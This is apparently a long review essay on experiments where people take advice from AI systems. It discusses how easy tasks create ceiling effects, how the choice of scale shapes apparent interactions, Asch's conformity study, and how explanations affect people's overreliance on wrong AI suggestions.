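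Showing each person more images doesn't solve the problem. Among people without advice, the spread of scores implies a correlation of about 0.33 between any two answers from the same person on the 40/60 images. With that correlation, one person's answers can't provide more information than about three independent decisions (1/0.33), however many images they classify. If errors clustered this strongly, a study designed to detect a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% would need nearly 800 people in each group, while Experiment 2 had about 100.

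The analysis also has to account for each person giving several answers. Treating each answer as if it came from a different person will produce significant differences far too often. Researchers can instead calculate one score per person and compare those scores, or use a multilevel model, which estimates how much people differ from one another as well as how much the advice changes their answers.

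### When the scale creates the difference

A larger study could detect a small improvement on an easy task, but how that improvement compares with one on a hard task depends on the measure used. Suppose advice halves the odds of an error, where the odds are the number of wrong answers for each right one. An error rate of 2% would fall to about 1%, a drop of 1 point, while an error rate of 30% would fall to 17.6%, a drop of about 12 points. The advice would appear to help much more on the hard task when measured in percentage points, but equally on both tasks when measured by the proportional change in odds.

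In statistical terms, the percentages show an interaction between advice and difficulty, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus discussed such interactions in memory research in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). Psychologists use scores to infer something they can't observe, like the strength of a memory, but they rarely know more about how the two are related than that a higher score means more of it. When that is all they know, they are free to stretch or compress parts of the scale, and doing so makes many interactions disappear. An interaction survives any such change only if the effect reverses direction, for example if advice raises scores on one task and lowers them on another.

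Loftus's argument applies to claims that people rely on AI more when a task is hard. A bigger gain in accuracy doesn't establish this, because the same influence can produce a small gain near the ceiling and a large one further below it. Even a change from a loss to a gain isn't enough, since the person who switched in 31% of disagreements lost points on the easy task and gained them on the hard one without changing how they used the advice. Researchers have to compare r and s to find out whether people's behaviour changes.

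The choice of scale also depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many diagnoses the software will correct should use percentage points, because 12 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients are worth more than one. A psychologist who wants to know whether people weigh advice differently has less reason to trust percentage points. Reporting both percentages and an odds ratio lets readers check whether the choice of scale matters. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for instance, reports an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20) alongside its 40.0% and 37.7%.

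Models of log-odds, such as logistic regression, take account of the limits at 0% and 100%, and they can include differences between people and between images. However, the log-odds scale is also an assumption. Suppose 1% of answers are slips of the finger that no advice could prevent, and that advice eliminates all other errors. The advice would cut the odds of an error roughly in half on a task with a 2% error rate, but by about 98% on a task with a 30% error rate. The model would then show an interaction between advice and task, even though the advice had eliminated every preventable error in both tasks.

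These models also can't make up for a lack of errors. Someone who makes two mistakes in 60 has about twice the odds of error as someone who makes one, so one extra mistake looks like a large effect. If nobody makes a mistake, the log-odds are infinite, and the model needs an extra assumption about how rare errors are to give a usable estimate.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how willing they are to give a particular answer. Researchers calculate the first, called d′, from the rates of correct detections and false alarms. Separating the two is useful when advice pushes people towards one answer, as the tissue-sample AI did by labelling 40/60 images as if they were mostly dark. If a false alarm means calling an image mostly dark when it isn't, the false alarm rate rose from about 2% without advice to 12% with it, while people still recognised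 nearly all the images that were mostly dark. A single accuracy score would not show that the advice affected the two kinds of image differently.

But d′ is also infinite for anyone with a perfect score. A common remedy is to count half an error of each kind. With 30 images of each kind, a perfect participant then gets a d′ of about 4.3, and with 300 of each, about 5.9. The difference comes entirely from the number of images, since neither participant made a mistake that could reveal the limits of their ability.

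## What can an easy task still show?

An easy task can show where an error came from. If people working alone almost never get a case wrong, and people who see bad advice about it often do, the advice must have caused most of those errors. Let p₀ be the error rate of people alone and p₁ the error rate of people who see wrong advice on the same cases. As long as the wrong advice doesn't also prevent errors, the share of errors that it caused is

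(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the imaginary study, people followed 8 of the AI's mistakes and would have made about 6 of those errors anyway, so the advice caused about a quarter of them. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment with warnings, people got 35% of the misleading images wrong when they had advice and no warning, and 4% when they worked alone, so the advice caused about 89% of the errors people made with it. When the share is that high, researchers can attribute most individual errors to the advice without asking people to answer first, which could change how they treat the advice.

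### Asch's lines

The classic experiment of this kind, Solomon Asch's study of group pressure, did not involve AI. Asch first reported the work in 1951 and gave a full account in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). About eight male students sat in a classroom and matched a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in turn. All but one were following Asch's instructions. The remaining student sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the others unanimously chose a line that was between ¾ inch and 1¾ inches too long or too short. On the other six they answered correctly, which made them more believable.

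In a control group, 37 students wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. They made three errors in 444 answers (0.7%) on the 12 critical comparisons. The 123 students who faced a wrong majority made errors 36.8% of the time. By the formula above, the majority caused about 98% of those errors.

The control group came from a different college and didn't have to speak in public, so the majority's answers weren't the only difference. But speaking in public doesn't seem to have caused errors by itself. When the majority was right, the 123 students who answered in public made three errors in 738 answers. The control group made six in 222 on the same comparisons, so a correct majority may have reduced errors by about 2 percentage points. As with the tissue samples, there was far more room for harm than for benefit. One or two careless students could have made all six of the control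 group's errors, so even this small benefit is uncertain.

Psychologists often cite Asch's experiment as high in experimental realism and low in mundane realism. Few people ever have to match lines while a whole room contradicts what they see. Yet the students took the situation seriously. Of the 44 students Asch asked, 82% said the disagreement had concerned them, and 40% of another 47 said they had doubted their own vision. One student felt "like a silly fool", and few seriously suspected a trick.

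An easy task doesn't guarantee this kind of involvement. Someone who sorts coloured dots at home for £1.30 may care very little about the answers, and errors caused by indifference would be less interesting.

### Was it sensible to follow?

On a hard task, it makes sense to follow an adviser who is more accurate than you, even though the advice will sometimes be wrong. People seem to lack this excuse for following wrong advice on an easy task, where they are nearly always right on their own and have no better judge to defer to.

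Asch's interviews complicate this. One student who went along with the majority eight times told him, "I know the group can't be wrong." That is reasonable if everyone judges independently and gets such lines right more than 99% of the time, because one person is then much more likely to be wrong than seven people are to make the same mistake. The argument fails if the group members are copying each other, and several students suspected that the rest of the group was copying the first speaker. Some of these students went along anyway. Others said they hadn't wanted to stand out.

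An AI's label is only one opinion, and in the tissue-sample experiments no group was listening when a participant rejected it. Suppose a person is right on 98.7% of images, the AI is right on 83.3%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the person is right are

(0.987 × 0.167) / (0.013 × 0.833) ≈ 15 to 1

On the 40/60 images, where people alone were right 94% of the time, the same calculation gives about 3 to 1. Deferring to this AI was therefore a bad policy, but participants could know that only if they had some idea of both accuracies. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment with warnings, one group had practised with feedback and had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They still made errors on 13% of the 40/60 images, and sensible deference is a poor explanation for those errors. Such deference is harder to rule out for people who received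 no figure and may have assumed that a medical AI had information they lacked. Researchers who want to exclude it should tell participants both the AI's accuracy and their own.

### Whether an effect can happen and how often it does

Asch's average error rate of 36.8% depended on the lines he chose and the order in which he showed them. The control group found all the critical comparisons easy, but the share of students who gave a wrong answer under pressure ranged from 17% on the first to 54% on the fourth. Individuals also differed widely. Of the 123 students, 29 never made an error on a critical comparison, six made one every time, and the median was three errors out of 12.

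Asch's experiment shows that a unanimous group can get people to deny a plain fact. It doesn't show how often people do this in general, although readers can easily think it does. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an analysis of how textbooks present Asch's work. Sixteen books mentioned that 75% of participants went along with the majority at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied it at least once.

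Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). Critics had objected that such experiments fail to generalise to the real world, and Mook replied that many experimenters never intend them to. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen even if it rarely does. He added that when researchers do generalise, an artificial setting may strengthen their case.

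One sound experiment can be enough to refute a general claim. For example, the tissue-sample experiments show that people who can do a task well without help don't always notice when an AI gets it wrong. This matters for regulation. Vicente and Matute point out that lawmakers rely on human supervisors to catch AI errors but haven't defined what adequate supervision requires. The experiments suggest that it requires more than being good at the task.

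Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, agreed with part of Mook's argument but suggested that he might have conceded too much to the critics. The word "invalidity" implies a defect, but an experiment that tests a theory may not need to resemble daily life at all.

More worryingly, the laboratory may create the effect. Mitchell (2012) compared effect sizes in laboratory and field studies and raised this concern about some of the effects. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, laboratory findings on gender differences held up particularly badly under more realistic conditions. Mitchell concluded that researchers have to judge external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting". In an experiment on AI advice, people might copy the AI because mistakes have no consequences for them and nobody tells them when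 they are wrong. The experiment would still show that copying can happen, but perhaps only under conditions that few workplaces share.

Leonard Berkowitz and Edward Donnerstein argued in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) that generalisation depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions. Making a task look like a workplace therefore wouldn't be enough to ensure that its results generalise. In the tissue-sample task, it matters whether participants felt they were diagnosing patients or just sorting dots. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that they didn't ask participants what a missed diagnosis or a false alarm meant to them.

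Showing that something can happen also teaches us less when there was little doubt that it could. Researchers had been documenting for more than two decades that people tend to follow wrong automated advice, so another demonstration adds little. The finding that people could keep making an AI's errors after it stopped advising them was more valuable, because the researchers knew of no earlier test of this.

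The table separates claims that an easy task can support from claims that need an estimate of size.

| Claim about AI advice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice can cause errors on cases that people would get right alone | One well-controlled experiment on an easy task |
| People who are good at a task may still miss the AI's errors | One well-controlled experiment on an easy task |
| People can repeat the AI's errors after it is gone | One such experiment, for the length of time it covers |
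| Doctors follow about a third of wrong recommendations | An estimate from doctors, using cases and software like their own |
| Software should display a warning about errors | An estimate of how many errors the warning prevents and how much good advice it makes people reject |
| A hospital would make fewer mistakes without the AI | Estimates of how often its doctors and the AI err on the same cases, and how often the doctors switch |

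The 35% error rate from the tissue-sample task can't support the last three claims. Suppose workers did follow 35% of wrong recommendations on easy cases. If the AI were wrong on 16.7% of cases, they would make about 58 of these errors per 1,000 cases, compared with three or four if it were wrong on 1%. The same experimental result could therefore reflect a serious problem or one that an employer might accept in return for faster work.

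### Wrong advice before or after a judgment

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, made a task easier in order to strengthen their argument. They tested whether people resist wrong AI advice better if they judge a case before seeing the advice. They modelled the experiment on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials see the system's assessment first, then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

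In Experiment 1, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven testimonies that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on screen. The other group did these steps in the opposite order. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability.

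On the third case, 66.2% of people who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. These cases weren't easy, since a third of people got the answer wrong without advice. By the formula at the start of this section, the AI caused slightly less than half of the errors among people who had seen its rating. Accuracy without advice was also low enough for correct advice to improve it. On the first two cases, 63.2% of people who had seen the AI's ratings were right both times, compared with 35.1% of those who hadn't.

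For Experiment 2, Agudo and colleagues kept only the five clearest testimonies per case. They reasoned that if wrong advice misled people even when the verdict was obvious, this would be clear evidence of a serious problem. They recruited 260 people, who gave their own judgments of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The advice was wrong in three of the cases.

| Testimonies and AI rating | Average judgment before seeing the rating | Average judgment after seeing the rating |
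|---|---|---|
| Innocent, AI wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilty, AI wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocent, AI right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilty, AI right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong ratings moved the average by 9 or 10 points, though it stayed on the correct side of the scale. Correct ratings moved it by only 2 to 3.5 points, and neither of those differences was significant. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct AI support may be less beneficial than it seems. But they had made the cases easier, which left less room for correct advice to help. They also changed the scale, the number of cases and the participants, so the experiments can't show why the benefit shrank.

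These comparisons also don't test whether it is better to judge first, because they compare people who had seen the AI's rating with people who hadn't seen it yet. Once both groups had seen the rating, judging first offered little protection. In Experiment 1, the share of right answers in the judge-first group fell from 66.2% to 43.2% when the wrong rating appeared. The other group ended at 36.8%, and a gap that small could easily be chance. In Experiment 2, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the other group were right on all three misleading cases while the AI's rating was on screen.

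Most people didn't copy the AI, however. In Experiment 1, with the wrong rating on screen, 25 of the 150 participants accepted it and 58 chose the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", which counted as inaccurate. The wrong advice seems to have made many people less sure without convincing them. A task with only two answers, like the one with tissue samples, can't show whether people were convinced or only less sure.

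Experiment 2 doesn't fully support the argument about obvious verdicts either. Nobody used the three-point scale before seeing the AI's rating, so the baseline error rate on that scale is unknown. Vicente and Matute's third experiment with warnings is stronger evidence because it measured how often people made mistakes on their own.

Even so, an effect found on an easy task won't necessarily be larger in a difficult job. Easy cases remove doubt about the answer, which is one reason to follow an AI. But a short online study also removes reasons to resist the AI, such as responsibility for a patient or a defendant. We need experiments that vary the difficulty to learn how people's reliance changes when the answer is harder to see.

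### Work that is easy one case at a time

Some jobs consist of many decisions, most of them easy, such as checking whether the name on an invoice matches the name on an account, or looking through X-ray images of bags that are nearly all harmless. A laboratory task with a low baseline error rate is a reasonable model of such work, at least in its difficulty.

An experiment with an easy task may still model the AI poorly. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* discusses baggage screening and the "seemingly simple" task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. In the studies it cites, people working with an AI were often less accurate than the AI alone. The article focuses mainly on people who override correct advice, partly because they feel responsible for the decision and want to contribute. The tissue-sample experiments could hardly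 detect this problem, because almost everyone could already classify the images on which the AI was right.

A laboratory version would also lack the conditions that make it hard to keep doing easy work well. A screener works for hours, perhaps with a queue waiting, and has to notice the occasional bag that isn't easy. Long shifts in which the AI is rarely wrong create further problems. The screener also has months to learn how the system behaves and may have to explain a mistake to a supervisor.

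Researchers could improve laboratory experiments by measuring time as well as errors. If someone takes six seconds per case alone and four with the AI, 6,000 cases take 6 hours and 40 minutes instead of 10 hours. Researchers can use an easy task to measure the time saved, along with the errors people make because they check less carefully.

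## Do people treat advice differently when the task is hard?

In the tissue-sample task, people followed about 31% of the wrong labels on images they would otherwise have classified correctly. Most of the evidence suggests that people treat advice differently on easy and hard cases, so that figure probably can't be used to predict what happens when people often get a decision wrong.

### Advice from other people

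Francesca Gino and Don Moore tested this with human advisers in 2007. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, saw another participant's estimate and could then revise their own. Researchers usually measure the influence of such advice as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 70 kg, sees advice of 80 kg and settles on 73 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Gino and Moore reported that people gave advice too little weight on easy estimates and too much on hard ones. They found the same pattern whether the advice appeared automatically or participants had to ask for it.

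"Too much" implies a correct amount. As LeCompte, in *How Investors Do (or Don't) Take Advice*, points out, the advisers were other participants who generally knew no more than the person they were advising. In that situation the best policy is to average the two estimates. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₐ²)

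where σₚ is the typical size of the person's errors and σₐ is the typical size of the adviser's. A harder photograph that doubles both leaves w at 0.5, so difficulty shouldn't have changed how much weight people gave the advice.

Cases that are hard for a person may not be hard for an AI. If difficulty doubles the person's errors but leaves the AI's unchanged, the best weight to put on the AI's advice, w, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Relying more on advice in hard cases can therefore be a mistake or good judgment, depending on how accurate the adviser is in those cases.

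There is now reason to doubt the 2007 results. Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a web page about who handled the paper's data, includes a statement that Moore updated in November 2024. He believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and says he never had access to the raw files. He also says that a replication failed to confirm the results and that he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

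Other research supports the general idea. *Seeking advice* cites Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, who found that people relied more on advice when they said they knew less. One explanation is that people usually favour their own estimate because they know the reasons for it but not for someone else's. On a hard question they have fewer reasons for their own estimate, so the adviser's seems less inferior.

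### When more depends on the answer

People may also care more about some decisions than others. In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) used a modified version of Asch's experiment to vary both the difficulty of the task and the incentive to be accurate. A stronger incentive made participants less likely to go along with the others' wrong answers when the task was easy, but more likely to do so when it was hard. A second study found the same increase in conformity on the hard task.

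A plausible reason is that people who care about being right look more carefully. If they can then see the answer for themselves, they realize that the others are wrong, but if they can't, what other people think may be the best evidence they have.

This complicates a common criticism of online experiments, that people copy the AI because nothing depends on their answers. The criticism may well hold for the tissue samples, where a participant who cared more could look again. But a radiologist who has already studied an unclear scan for a long time might give the software more weight because a patient's health is at stake. Low-stakes studies could therefore overstate overreliance on easy cases and understate it on hard ones.

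*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) examined advice taking outside the laboratory, among game-show contestants who could consult family, celebrities or the average of viewers from their home town. Contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, more than they gave their own estimates, and were more likely to ask for it when the stakes were higher. Those who had won more of the previous rounds gave it less weight. Contestants' estimates overall didn't improve much after the advice. The stakes weren't randomly assigned, and contestants were performing in public, which could have affected how they used advice.

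### Advice from an algorithm

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) varied the difficulty of a task on which people received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. In three online experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy photograph was a corner of a hard one, enlarged to the same size, so the two showed similar scenes with very different numbers of people.

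Participants gave an estimate, saw the advice and then estimated again. The advice was labeled either as coming from "an algorithm trained on 5,000 images" or as the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was the true number under both labels, so a difference in how participants responded to the labels couldn't come from the quality of the advice.

In the first experiment, the weight of advice was 0.15 higher on hard photographs than on easy ones in the simplest analysis, and 0.08 higher in an analysis that also accounted for factors like confidence and accuracy. The algorithm label raised the weight by 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.036 on hard ones. This further increase was 0.038 in the second experiment and 0.037 in the third. Difficulty made people favour the algorithm over the crowd slightly more each time, but it had a larger effect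 on how much they used advice from either source.

They were right to do so in the first two experiments, since their own estimates were less accurate on hard photographs and the advice was always correct. The third experiment tested judgment better because half the advice was double the true number. On easy photographs, people gave accurate advice about 0.11 more weight than inflated advice. If the variables were coded as the researchers describe, this difference shrank by 0.146 on hard photographs, which would have eliminated it. That makes sense, because people can see that 40 is wrong for a crowd of 20 but can't easily tell 2,000 from 4,000 in a stadium.

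Other experiments have had mixed results on the effect of difficulty. Logg and colleagues found that it didn't affect people's preference for algorithms over human advisers, but Abeliuk and colleagues found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. In an experiment by Cao and Huang, participants spent longer looking at an AI's recommendations on hard tasks but didn't agree with them more often.

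Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, found that people disagreed with the AI more on harder tasks. They put 256 people into pairs and asked each pair to choose the best of ten travel routes. Some pairs had to consider four constraints, such as fares and travel times, while others had eight. Some knew the exact values, while others saw only ranges or probabilities. Pairs were less accurate and disagreed with the AI more when they had more constraints or less certain information. Yet the advice improved their decisions in every condition, especially when there were eight constraints.

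More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the pairs were less willing to follow the AI. With ten routes to choose from, people who make more mistakes will match a mostly correct AI less often even if they ignore it completely. Discussion may also have made these pairs more confident in their own choice than a person working alone would be.

If difficulty changes how often people switch to the AI's answer, it can greatly alter the effect of advice. In the earlier example, someone who scores 70% alone gains about 4 points by switching to an 83.3% accurate AI's answer in 31% of disagreements. If difficulty makes people switch in half of disagreements, they gain nearly 7. But if the hard cases also lower the AI's score, to 60% for example, the same increase in switching raises the loss from 3 points to 5.

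### Two experiments on explanations

Researchers have also studied whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes, and whether this depends on task difficulty. Two experiments appear to have produced opposite results.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes with four possible exits, only one of them reachable. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the 340 participants in the first study, it also drew its route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

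Without explanations, people followed wrong suggestions much more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. Drawing the route reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. In an exploratory analysis, drawing the route also raised accuracy on the hard mazes.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. For some of the biographies, they saw an AI's prediction, and 97 of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The study focused on 14 biographies that the AI misclassified. Each participant judged nine of these alone and the other five with the AI, mixed in with 14 that it classified correctly.

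The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked alone. On the easiest of the 14 biographies, about 92% of people chose the same profession, compared with about 47% on the hardest. Disagreement measures how hard it is to choose an answer rather than how often people are wrong, so a biography that nearly everyone misread in the same way would count as easy.

Explanations reduced agreement with the AI's wrong predictions on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank on harder biographies and disappeared on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

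| | Mazes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a case hard | The route takes longer to find | More than one profession seems plausible |
| Explanation | The AI's route, drawn on the maze | The words that influenced the AI |
| How people can tell that the AI is wrong | The route goes through a wall | The highlighted words don't fit their own reading |
| Effect on overreliance in easy cases | No clear difference | Reduced it in the main analysis |
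| Effect on overreliance in hard cases | Reduced it | No reduction |

The conflict is less clear in the data than in the table. On easy mazes, the estimated reduction in overreliance was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −1.7 to 2.2 on the model's scale. The estimate for hard mazes was 1.7, so the study can't rule out an equally large benefit on easy ones. There may also have been a floor effect, with little overreliance for explanations to reduce. The researchers kept only easy mazes that all six of their test participants had solved, and people who can see the right exit seldom follow a wrong suggestion.

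The biography results are also uncertain. The interaction between explanations and difficulty was significant for agreement with the wrong AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also collected answers without AI, so they could measure how far agreement with the wrong AI exceeded the errors people would have made anyway. This increase didn't differ significantly between people with and without explanations at any of the three levels of difficulty (smallest p = 0.14).

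### Does the cost of checking explain the difference?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. In a simple version of this argument, checking is worthwhile when

q·d·V > C

- q is the chance that the AI is wrong.
- d is the chance that checking will reveal the right answer when it is.
- V is the value of a right answer.
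- C is the cost of checking.

In a hard maze, checking the AI's answer takes a lot of effort because people have to search for the route themselves. Drawing the AI's route reduces that effort, since they only need to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In an easy maze, checking already takes little effort, so the drawing saves them little.

Their other studies support this account. People followed the AI's mistakes more when it described its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it drew the route, and about as much as when it gave no explanation. In an exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

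They also varied the payment for each correct hard maze. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and checking always finds the right exit, checking adds 0.2 cents to expected earnings when the payment is 1 cent and 10 cents when it is 50 cents. The 114 participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the payment was higher. In a final study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

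The effort of checking doesn't explain the results for the biographies nearly as well. All of the biographies take about the same effort to read, and the highlights are no harder to look at when the profession is unclear. But an unclear profession makes it harder to tell whether the AI is wrong. A reader who is sure that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI has relied on the wrong words. A reader who can't decide between surgeon and physician sees only why the AI chose one of them, and the reason may seem sensible. In a maze, by contrast, anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong, even without knowing which exit is right.

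Explanations are therefore most likely to help when they make the AI's answer easy to check and the check can settle the question. Fok and Weld similarly argued that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. This reconciles the two patterns, but it does not yet explain the benefit on easy biographies, where people hardly needed help. Perhaps the highlights drew some people's attention back to a text they had skimmed.

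A direct test would vary both kinds of difficulty in the same task. Some biographies could be long but clear and others short but ambiguous, all with the same style of explanation. If the account is right, highlighting the decisive sentence should help with the long biographies and do little for the ambiguous ones.

The difference between effort and ambiguity may also explain why higher pay reduced overreliance on advice in hard mazes, whereas stronger incentives increased conformity on the hard task that Baron and colleagues used in 1996. People can solve a maze by trying harder. If extra effort couldn't settle the judgments in the 1996 task, participants who badly wanted to be right had more reason to rely on the group.

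### Why do people follow wrong advice?

A person who doesn't look at the case, one who fears blame and one who can't tell what the right answer is may all give the same wrong answer, but they need different kinds of help.

People who haven't checked the AI's advice need a reason to check it or an easier way to do so. Higher pay and clearer explanations both worked in the maze experiments, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using explanations when people make many easy decisions, such as in clear-cut content moderation cases. Another option is to force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in earlier research this reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice.

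Better explanations won't do much for someone who knows the AI is wrong and follows it anyway. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, identified three reasons why people accept advice: to share responsibility, to improve their judgments, and to avoid rejecting help completely. The last reason led even experienced participants to take some advice from novices. If employees have to answer for mistakes they make by overriding the software but not for those they make by following it, the employer would have to change that, perhaps by treating both kinds of error alike and protecting people who record a reasonable objection. Telling employees to be more careful could make things worse if they take it to mean they shouldn't contradict the software.

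When the right answer is truly uncertain, following the AI may be the best available choice even if it turns out to be wrong. Warning people that the AI makes mistakes doesn't help them find those mistakes, and higher stakes may lead them to rely on it more. They need better evidence about the case, such as another test, an independent opinion or information about the kinds of case where the AI tends to fail. Zhang and colleagues mention two medical examples. In one, the software cited medical literature alongside its recommendations. In the other, it explained a heart diagnosis with a diagram of the murmur, which doctors already know how to read.

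Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. If people make fewer errors when they have to open the image before answering, some of them had been answering without looking at it. If they follow the AI less when nobody will know who overrode it, they were probably worried about blame. And if they study a case for a long time, report low confidence and still follow the wrong advice when their answers are private, they are probably uncertain. This last test needs cases that people find hard even when they try.

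## How many errors should people make without the AI?

People have to make some errors without the AI, or its advice has nothing to correct. But if they mostly fail and the AI mostly succeeds, they can improve a lot just by copying it, so their improvement is weak evidence that they can judge its advice. The best error rate for an experiment therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI is.

### People who are better or worse than the AI

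Across 370 effect sizes, Vaccaro and colleagues found synergy, where people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone, when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) but not when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Augmentation, the improvement over people alone, was larger when the AI was better than people (g = 0.74) than when it was worse (g = 0.46, the same figure as for synergy because both measures then compare against people alone). An experimenter who picks a task that is hard for people and easy for the AI will therefore tend to find more augmentation and less synergy.

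In Cabrera and colleagues' two tasks, the smaller gain in accuracy is better evidence of good judgment. On hotel reviews, participants gained 14 points, but someone who switched to the AI's answer in a random 78% of disagreements would have gained the same amount. On bird photographs, switching at random would have pulled people down from 81% towards the AI's 73%. They gained 9 points instead, so they must have been able to tell good advice from bad at least some of the time.

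*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a rule for combining a person's and an AI's answers generally can't produce synergy if it considers only how accurate each is overall. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, also criticize studies that only compare people with and without AI, because that comparison can't show whether a gain comes from substituting the AI's work for the person's or requires both.

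People were more accurate than the AI on both the tissue-sample task and the bird task, but advice lowered their accuracy on the tissue samples and raised it by 9 points on the birds. The tissue-sample participants didn't gain because they made so few errors without the AI that advice had little to correct. On the bird task, people got 19 of every 100 photographs wrong. If people and the AI made their errors independently, the AI was right about roughly 14 of those 19. To gain 9 points, people must have corrected at least 65% of those 14 errors. If the tissue-sample participants had corrected the same share of their errors on samples the AI got right, they would have gained about 0.2 points.

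The ceiling doesn't explain why they lost 4.5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that skilled people know when to trust themselves doesn't seem to hold here. One difference may be that all of the AI's errors fell on a single kind of image, so they looked like a rule. Participants also got no feedback, which Berger and colleagues tentatively link to lower synergy. The 0.46 is an average of very different results, so one exception doesn't contradict it.

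### Choosing the cases

Researchers usually set the difficulty by trying out the cases on people who work without the AI and keeping those with a suitable error rate. In an early example, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used four tasks, including dating a painting and spotting sarcasm, each with 32 two-option questions chosen to cover a range of difficulty. People got between 64% and 73% right before they saw advice that was about 80% accurate, and between 74% and 77% afterwards.

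Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied advice from one, three or five AIs at a time. Their 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Tsuchiya and Baba looked for tasks that people would get 60–70% right alone, which they considered understandable but challenging, and chose AIs that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. Participants' first answers were 64% accurate on average. Advice from three AIs led to better final decisions than advice from one on incomes and dating, and advice from five did no better than advice from one.

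The researchers hit their target, but an average error rate can hide cases where people have little room to improve. When all three AIs agreed about someone's income, advice didn't improve accuracy, probably because people already did well on those cases. People can also respond differently to advice on tasks of similar difficulty. Those advised by one AI switched to its right answers 59% of the time on incomes but only 36% of the time on reoffending, perhaps because they were reluctant to let an AI decide about a defendant.

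Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used much harder cases in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants chose which of eight pictures completed a visual pattern. In a first study, 27 students got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. For the second study, Cohen and colleagues combined puzzles that most of those students had got wrong with other hard ones, partly to avoid a ceiling effect. The 20 participants who worked alone got 24.6% right. The other 80 saw an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten, and scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw with its answer.

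This is clear evidence of augmentation. But a participant who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, and the four kinds of support didn't differ significantly from one another. Cohen and colleagues also measured how often people chose the right picture when the AI was wrong, which ranged from 16.2% to 37.5%. These low rates may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles rather than severe overreliance. People alone solved only about a quarter of the puzzles, and someone who rejects the AI's picture still has to find the right one among the other seven. On puzzles this hard, it would help to report separately how often people rejected the AI's picture and then chose another wrong one.

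Their third study used LSAT questions, again with a 60% accurate AI. People who also saw the AI's explanations scored 72.5%, well above the AI. However, nobody in this study worked alone, so there is no baseline error rate. The questions were meant to be fairly hard, but we can't tell how hard they were, or whether the 72.5% reflects synergy.

The table compares how many chances the AI had to help and to mislead people in these tasks. Except for the tissue samples, the counts assume that people and the AI make errors independently. If they tend to err on the same cases, both true counts are smaller.

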